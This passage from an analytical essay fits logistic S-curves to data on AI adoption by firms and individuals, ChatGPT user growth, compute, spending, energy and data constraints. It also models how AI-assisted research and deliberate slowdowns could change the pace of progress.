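Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the 24 remaining comparable readings, from 16 November 2025 to 4 October 2026. Once a forecaster has chosen a ceiling K, two readings are enough to draw the log-odds line, ln(N / (K − N)), which reaches zero at the midpoint. The table uses the first and last of these readings.

| | Ceiling of 100% of firms | Ceiling of 50% of firms |
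|---|---|---|
| Log-odds on 16 November 2025 (17.3%) | −1.56 | −0.64 |
| Log-odds on 4 October 2026 (24.6%) | −1.12 | −0.03 |
| Rise in log-odds per year | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Midpoint | late December 2028 | late October 2026 |
| Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | 8.7 years | 6.4 years |

With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds must rise another 1.12 to reach the midpoint, which would take about 2.2 years at 0.50 a year. With a ceiling of 50%, firms were almost at the midpoint in October 2026. Both speeds fall between those Griliches found for hybrid corn in Tennessee and Iowa.

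These dates illustrate the method and are not forecasts. A straight line passes through any two points, so the calculation cannot show whether the curve is logistic. The dates are also unstable. If the last reading had been 21.8%, on 26 July, the midpoints would have been August 2029 and January 2027. The next ten weeks of data moved the first midpoint by eight months.

The next table averages all 24 readings in blocks of six, so each average covers every group of firms and has less noise than a single reading.

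| 12 weeks ending | Average share of firms using AI | Increase in percentage points | Increase in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | – | – |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 | 5.8% |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 | 9.9% |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 | 12.1% |

Adoption was still accelerating in the autumn, which suggests that the midpoint of the S-curve lies ahead. This is also evidence against a ceiling of 50%, because with that ceiling, growth in percentage points would have been levelling off by the summer.

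But percentage growth was rising too, which does not happen on a single logistic curve. This is probably because large and small firms are on separate curves. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), use grew until May among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. At that point, fewer than 20% of firms with up to four employees, which make up about 57% of all firms, used AI. By October, their average was 23.3%. When such a large group starts to catch up, growth in total use can speed up even if each group follows an ordinary S-curve.

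Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI around the end of 2025. In retail, only about 14% of firms used it in May 2026. Nobody knows how high the share will eventually rise in any of these groups.

It is easier to tell whether firms are in the steep phase than to date the midpoint. A share of 24.6% lies between 10% and 90% of any ceiling from just over 27% to 100%. So if the curve is roughly logistic, American firms' use of AI, on the bureau's broader definition, is in its steep phase unless growth stops almost at once.

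### An early plateau and a short-range forecast

Some observers announced a slowdown in 2025. In September the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the old series, which showed use among firms with at least 250 employees slipping from about 14% to 12%. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used later data from the same survey and concluded that demand looked "surprisingly flimsy". It also cited Ramp's figures, which had levelled off after reaching 40% in early 2025. The slowdown may have been real, but use had not peaked. Ramp's figure has since passed 50%, and on the Census Bureau's new question, use among the largest firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

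Firms' plans have been a better guide over short periods. The bureau also asks whether a firm expects to use AI within six months. The answers from November 2025 to January 2026 implied a rate of 22%, and the July readings of actual use were 21.5% and 21.8%. EIG, an American research group, noticed the same lag earlier. Expected use began to climb in August 2024, and actual use sped up about six months later. Forecasting from firms' plans doesn't require assuming a ceiling on adoption, but it is limited to the period those plans cover.

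### ChatGPT's weekly users

A second series, from OpenAI's announcements, covers only ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and 800 million in early October, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports more than 1.2 billion by the end of September 2026. ChatGPT therefore added about 48 million users a month in the first interval and 34 million in the second.

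These three figures suggest that ChatGPT's growth was steepest in 2025. If the midpoint of its S-curve fell between March and October of that year, growth would level off at between 1 and 1.6 billion users.

ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News. In late July it was still just short of a billion, seven months behind OpenAI's target, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

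| Interval | Users added | Users added per month |
|---|---|---|
| End of March to early October 2025 | 300 million | 48 million |
| Early October 2025 to late February 2026 | 100 million | 21 million |
| Late February to late July 2026 | 100 million | 20 million |
| Late July to end of September 2026 | 200 million | about 90 million |

ChatGPT added users faster between July and September than in any other period in the table. This followed ten months of slower growth, from which a forecaster in July could have concluded that the midpoint of the S-curve had passed. Rounding alone probably does not explain the change. Even if the true figure was 50 million higher in July and 50 million lower in September, ChatGPT still added users about as fast as in 2025.

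Two months is too short a period to establish a new trend, though. Students returning from summer holidays may account for part of the rise, and OpenAI may have changed whom it counts. The July figure also came from a press report about internal numbers, while the others came from company announcements.

Even a lasting slowdown in ChatGPT's growth would not show that chatbots in general had stopped spreading, because people could be choosing rivals instead. Google says a billion people use its Gemini app each month, and Meta claimed more than a billion monthly users for its assistant in autumn 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that these figures are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's because they are monthly. Adding the figures together would also overstate the number of chatbot users, because many people use more than one.

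### Individuals, computers and the internet

In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) estimate that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. If individual use on this broad measure follows a logistic curve, it has passed its midpoint, because the midpoint is half the ceiling and the ceiling cannot exceed 100%.

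AI adoption probably does not follow a logistic curve closely. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through the last two yearly figures would put 10% adoption in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. Even a ceiling of 60% would put the start of the steep phase in early 2022. Instead, millions of people tried the new tools within months and growth then slowed, which fits an asymmetric curve with a long upper part. On such a curve, adoption could keep rising longer than a logistic fit would suggest.

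The same economists compared generative AI with earlier technologies in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), measuring how fast each spread after its first mass-market product. Generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer. Its overall use, at work and at home, had spread faster than that of either the computer or the internet.

The comparison depends on the starting date, because a technology's spread looks slower if the count begins with its first experimental versions. Early personal computers were expensive, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. The rapid spread of AI is therefore stronger evidence of how easy it is to try than of how much people's work has changed.

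### First use, regular use and deep use

Trying a chatbot, using one every week and building a job around it are separate steps, and each can have its own adoption curve. Daily users cannot outnumber all users of AI, so deeper use usually has a lower ceiling. It may also start later, because people need time to learn what the tools are good for.

Allen gives figures for generative AI at work from the quarterly survey that Bick and colleagues run:

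| Share of workers using generative AI | November 2024 | November 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all | 31.0% | 40.7% | 31% |
| At least once in the past week | 26.3% | 35.2% | 34% |
| Every day in the past week | 9.1% | 12.0% | 32% |

Daily use, at 12%, grew at nearly the same percentage rate as use of any kind, which does not suggest that it is at a much earlier stage. On a logistic curve, percentage growth slows as use approaches its ceiling. If both curves had the same r, similar growth rates would therefore put both at about the same fraction of their ceilings, and the ceiling for daily use would be only about 30% of the ceiling for use of any kind. Alternatively, daily use could have a higher ceiling than that and a lower r. Two surveys are not enough to tell which is the case.

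Even the growth in daily use depends on which months are compared. Mint, citing the same researchers, puts daily use at 12.1% in August 2024 and 12.6% in August 2025, which looks like stagnation. But from November to November, it rose by almost a third. Weekly use has kept growing in 2026, and by the second quarter nearly four in ten workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, according to Poleg.

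The group's latest work, the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), measures depth by task. The share of workers who use AI is at least a fifth in more than 80% of occupations and for more than 40% of job tasks, but it reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks. How far AI appears to have spread therefore depends heavily on the threshold used.

Use within firms is similarly shallow. The Census Bureau now asks about 15 business functions, such as marketing and customer service, and Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that use AI used it in three or fewer. In a survey of business executives that Allen cites, 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and another 29% for one to five hours.

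AI adoption appears to be nearing its ceiling among the small businesses in a Goldman Sachs survey, but few have fully integrated AI into their core operations. The bank surveyed 2,473 people who had completed its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026. The yearly gain fell from 21 percentage points to 9, as it does in the upper part of an S-curve. Only 18% of those users had fully integrated AI. Owners who seek out business training are not typical, which helps explain why their adoption was slowing while adoption among all firms was speeding up.

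ChatGPT's users show a similar gap. OpenAI's tools for office work and programming, ChatGPT Work and Codex, had 35 million weekly users in September 2026, about 3% of ChatGPT's total. That is still a big increase from the spring, when OpenAI reported just over two million weekly users for Codex, though the September figure also includes ChatGPT Work.

Total AI use is the number of users multiplied by the average use per person. If the number of users stopped growing but average use rose from one hour a week to five, total use would grow fivefold while a count of users showed a plateau.

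### Use without progress, and progress without use

Adoption could continue for years even if models stopped improving, just as air travel kept growing after aircraft stopped getting faster. On the line with a ceiling of 100%, the share of firms using AI would rise from a quarter in October 2026 to three quarters in early 2031. Part of that growth would not depend on better models, because firms need time to train staff, change their procedures and see whether AI benefits their competitors. How much of the growth would still happen if models stopped improving is uncertain, since some firms may be waiting for AI that makes fewer mistakes.

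Capability can also improve while adoption slows. Between October 2025 and July 2026, ChatGPT's growth fell to less than half its earlier rate, although new models kept raising the best score on the ECI. Someone who mainly wants help with emails may not notice that the latest model is better at research mathematics. A firm that needs a task done correctly almost every time may wait until AI is reliable enough, then adopt it quickly. Steady progress in capability can therefore lead to long pauses and sudden jumps in use.

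Growth in AI capability can raise the ceiling of the adoption curve, which is the number of firms that will eventually use AI. A model that can do a new kind of work gives some firms their first reason to adopt it. A midpoint calculated from today's ceiling will then be too early, much as forecasts for American oil production proved wrong after fracking. If capability stalls, the ceiling is more likely to stay where it is, and a curve fitted to adoption data becomes more reliable.

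## What could slow the growth or prolong it

While AI is still growing, a curve fitted to its growth data gives little indication of where it will level off. The alternative is to measure how fast each input to AI development is growing and estimate when it will run short. But developers can often replace a scarce input with a more plentiful one, so a shortage may slow progress less than expected.

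Epoch AI identified four constraints that could stop the computing power used in AI training from growing about fourfold a year: electricity, chip manufacturing, data and a "latency wall", which is a limit that unavoidable delays place on the speed of calculations in a training run. Epoch AI notes that fourfold annual growth is unusual even among fast-spreading technologies, since mobile phone adoption grew at most twofold a year and solar installation 1.5-fold. Money is also a constraint, and its limits are the easiest to calculate.

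### Computing power

The total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. By the end of 2025 it was equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

The first figure is for the total and the second is for additions to it. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will also fall towards 2.5-fold, even if no limit is near. Epoch AI sees some evidence that additions have slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

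The leading developers have grown faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. This growth was possible because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

That room is limited. If the three companies started at 25% and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise 1.6-fold a year and reach 100% in about three years. They would have to slow down before then, because Google, Meta and others also need chips.

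Developers have also increased the computation used to train each model by training for longer. Training runs have lengthened by 26% to 50% a year, but many now exceed 100 days, and Epoch AI expects them to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year through 2030. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If growth in training time slowed from 38% to 15% a year and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 4.2-fold a year.

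### Spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta buy much of this computing power. After their first-quarter results, the Financial Times put their planned capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment) for 2026 at about $725 billion, compared with $410 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by the end of October the companies' own guidance totaled $720–740 billion.

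That range was slightly lower than in July because Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, so the cut does not suggest weak demand. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

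The nearest limit on this spending is the cash the companies' businesses generate. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at these four companies and Oracle was growing by 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. It calculated that spending would catch up with cash flow around the third quarter. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year and generated $542.9 billion. Epoch AI's calculation was about right, although it looked only a few months ahead.

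If both growth rates continued, capital expenditure would be nearly twice operating cash flow within two years. The companies can cover the difference by drawing on reserves, borrowing or selling shares, and some have begun to do so. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. Investors may not accept this indefinitely. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that fears about AI spending helped to erase that amount from the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies.

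A case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The five companies also remain profitable, partly because their accounts spread the cost of equipment over its useful life.

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows past spending by the largest data-centre companies and the consensus forecast for coming years. Its totals for 2025 and 2026 are higher than those for the four companies above.

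| Year | Spending in billions of dollars | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 | 777 | +87% |
| 2027 | about 1,100 | +42% |
| 2028 | about 1,200 | +9% |
| 2029 | about 1,100 | −8% |
| 2030 | about 1,200 | +9% |

The forecasts in the table fit an S-curve in yearly spending that is almost at its ceiling, but they are weak evidence of a limit unless forecasters can explain what would stop spending at $1.2 trillion. The IEA made similar projections for solar, repeatedly assuming that rapid growth was about to end.

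### How long a tenfold rise in spending would last

Suppose yearly spending on AI computing could rise tenfold and no further. How long growth in computing power could continue then depends on price-performance, meaning how much computing power a dollar buys. If purchases of computing power grow by a factor g each year and price-performance improves by a factor p, spending has to grow by g/p. The tenfold allowance then lasts

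ln 10 / ln(g/p) years.

New computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year and capital expenditure 1.7-fold, which suggests a p of about 1.5. That is probably too high, because companies have also shifted spending from other equipment to AI chips. With a p of 1.4 and the AI Index's growth rate of 3.3, spending would have to rise 2.36-fold a year. It would be 5.6 times today's level after two years and would reach the tenfold limit after 2.7 years.

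| Yearly improvement in price-performance | Years of 3.3-fold growth | Years of 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 1.4-fold | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 2-fold | 4.6 | 10.3 |

A tenfold rise is a generous assumption, since it would take the four companies' spending from about $730 billion a year to $7.3 trillion. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks was already 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, so ten times as much would be 14% of an economy of the same size. If spending instead levelled off at the $1.2 trillion in Vanguard's table, 3.3-fold growth could continue for only about half a year beyond 2026.

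But if spending stopped growing, computing power would grow much more slowly rather than plateau. With constant spending and a p of 1.4, companies would still buy 40% more computing power each year than the year before, so their yearly purchases would double about every two years instead of every seven months.

### Electricity, chips and memory

Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to New York state's peak demand. This estimate is the rated power of the chips sold, multiplied by about 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, power capacity grew about 2.7-fold and computing capacity 3.3-fold. Five more doublings would take power capacity to about 950 gigawatts, or thirty times New York's peak. Such growth can't continue for long, but these figures don't show what year it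 will end.

Better chips would again ease the limit set by electricity. The leading ones deliver about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago, an improvement of 26% a year. If the electricity supply stopped growing, operators could still increase their computing power faster than that while they replaced their old chips, and at roughly that rate afterward.

Chip production depends on very few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all leading AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the main suppliers of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were this memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, rather than the supply of processors themselves.

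Manufacturers can ease such shortages by building more factories, and output still appears to be rising quickly. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The reliance on TSMC carries a different risk, because an accident or conflict that closed its factories could suddenly halt growth. Such a halt would not be evidence of how close AI was to the top of an S-curve.

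### Training text

Developers may run out of human-written text to train on between 2026 and 2032, according to Epoch AI projections cited by Stanford HAI. Some leading researchers say high-quality text has already run out. Online text is also becoming harder to use, because by one estimate more than half of newly published online content has been AI-generated since January 2025.

The obvious substitute for human text is synthetic data, which AI models produce. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text in pretraining. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text alone. Training entirely on synthetic data has worked for small models and narrow tasks, but not for large general-purpose models.

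There is better evidence that synthetic data helps in later stages of training, where it has improved reasoning and other skills. Developers can also get more from the text they have by removing duplicates and poor material. Running out of text would therefore limit one way of improving models, as we would expect from Ge and colleagues' model of successive S-curves.

### Slowing from 2027 or growth until 2030

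The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. One reason to expect a slowdown around then is that the rapid growth in computing power used to train models to reason may not last. It started from a small base, so developers could multiply it many times before its cost became a large part of the total. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others said in early 2025 that they could not sustain that growth for more than one or two years, a period that ends close to Ord's date. The ECI's growth had not slowed by September 2026, but this is not yet strong evidence against his forecast.

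Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives a broader reason. When ChatGPT appeared, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, most of them for video games. Vast amounts of digital text also existed, and most office work had moved to computers. AI companies could grow quickly by repurposing these resources, but they can do that only once. After that, their growth depends on how fast people can build new factories and power stations.

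The computer scientist Sara Hooker questions the value of more scale because she sees declining returns from making models larger. Stanford HAI offers some support for this view, reporting that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several benchmarks. "Comparable" is generous, because on one of these benchmarks, a school mathematics contest, the related OLMo 3 scored 78.1% and Grok 4 92.7%, so the smaller model made three times as many mistakes.

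If Hooker is right that returns are declining, the next tenfold increase in computing power will achieve less than the last one. But if better methods allow small models to catch up with large ones, progress depends less on computing power, and a shortage of chips would do less harm. Epoch AI estimates that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. That improvement could continue after spending levels off, unless researchers need ever more computing power to discover and test new techniques.

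Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in computing power, investment, data, hardware and energy can feasibly continue until 2030, and that exponential growth in them is likely. It gives three kinds of change as the most credible reasons these trends might break. Investors or governments could turn against further growth, or chips or energy could run short, and either would probably slow growth. AI could also automate much of its own research, which could speed growth up.

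Optimists can also point to demand. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Companies with more customers than they can serve have good reason to keep building. But serving them uses chips that developers could otherwise use for research, so high demand could temporarily slow progress in capability.

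Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because computing power could grow until 2030 while each increase brings a smaller gain in capability. Ord's forecast would be wrong if capability kept improving at its recent pace well after 2027. Epoch AI's forecast is about inputs, so it would be wrong if they stopped growing on trend before 2030, however capable the models were by then.

### AI that speeds up AI research

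The analysis so far treats better AI as the result of the inputs, but AI can also contribute to its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is speeding up its development work by delegating a growing share of it to AI. Anthropic writes that "recursive self-improvement", in which AI would design its successors without human help, has not happened and is not inevitable.

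Using AI more in research does not necessarily make progress accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates ordinary feedback, which most technologies have, from "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up progress even if the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed. Even full automation of AI research need not produce self-sustaining acceleration, because the difficulty of new discoveries may grow faster than AI's ability to make them.

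A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose that doubling AI's capability multiplies the research done per year by 2^s, while each further doubling takes 2^d times as much research as the last. The time between doublings then changes by a factor of

2^(d − s)

The ratio s/d measures the strength of the feedback loop. If it is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates by itself. If it is less than 1, doublings take longer and longer unless people add researchers or computing power.

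Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple model, that puts s/d between 0.1 and 0.2. If s/d is 0.2 and d is 1, a doubling that takes one year is followed by doublings that take 1.7 and 3 years. Naam still expects very fast progress compared with other technologies, and he admits that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

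A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress while outside inputs keep growing. In the model, it eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s/d). If s/d is 0.2, Naam's upper value, progress is 25% faster than without the loop. For the pace to double, s/d would have to be 0.5.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that progress had become drastically faster, while the company itself had found no sustained doubling of pace. Both can be true if progress was, say, 60% faster. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. If AI caused all of that speed-up and the faster pace lasts, the ratio would be 0.5, well above Naam's estimate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would give ratios from 0.23 to 0.67.

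All of these values are below 1, so Anthropic's progress could have sped up a great deal without being close to a runaway acceleration. The ratio would rise if AI took over tasks that now hold researchers up, but it could be lower than these figures suggest if companies gain a one-off boost from adopting new tools. Use of the tools is a poor guide to their effect. Spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI, while the best public score on the ECI has risen almost in a straight line.

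Feedback can also run through the wider economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models an economy where discoveries in one field help research in others and higher output funds more research. For example, AI might help engineers design better chips, and the profits could finance the next generation of models. Several such loops might sustain themselves together even if each is too weak to do so alone.

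Ord argues that explosive growth, with capability rising towards infinity at a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. His argument depends on the generation time, the time AI takes to produce its next improved version. Suppose each generation doubles capability. If the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total time has no limit, so growth is faster than exponential but capability never reaches infinity. If a generation always takes at least a month, growth is at most exponential. Because training runs can take over 100 days, the generation time probably cannot shrink very far without new methods.

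How faster research would change an S-curve depends on what limits the growth. If electricity or chips set the ceiling, faster research would make the curve steeper and bring AI to the ceiling sooner. If AI found ways to do more with the same chips, it would raise the ceiling. A fundamentally new technique could start another curve.

### Deliberate slowdowns

Developers or governments may also choose to slow progress, as OpenAI did on a small scale when it paused training in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace. Such a decision delays when AI reaches a given level of capability, but does not necessarily lower the level it can eventually reach.

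In the logistic equation, a complete six-month pause delays the rest of the curve by six months. Permanently halving r doubles the length of the steep phase, from 4.4 years to 8.8 if r was 1. Neither changes the ceiling K.

A deliberate slowdown can look like saturation. Suppose AI is at 30 on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate, r, of 1, so it grows by 21 units a year. If developers halve the pace, growth falls to 10.5 units. A forecaster who still assumed an r of 1 would solve 10.5 = 30 × (1 − 30/K) and get a ceiling, K, of about 46. They would conclude that AI was 65% of the way to its ceiling, when it was only 30% of the way.

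Extra computing power and research bring little improvement once a technology is saturated, which distinguishes saturation from a deliberate slowdown. In a deliberate slowdown, developers hold back computing power or models that would bring an improvement if they used them. Progress may then be unusually fast when the restrictions end, because chips and ideas have accumulated. But a long slowdown could make later progress slower if investors lost interest and companies stopped building data centres.

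A permanent legal limit on computing power could produce a real plateau, or leave only slow growth from better methods, for as long as governments enforced it. A fitted curve might describe the results well, but its ceiling would reflect the law and could move as soon as the law changed.
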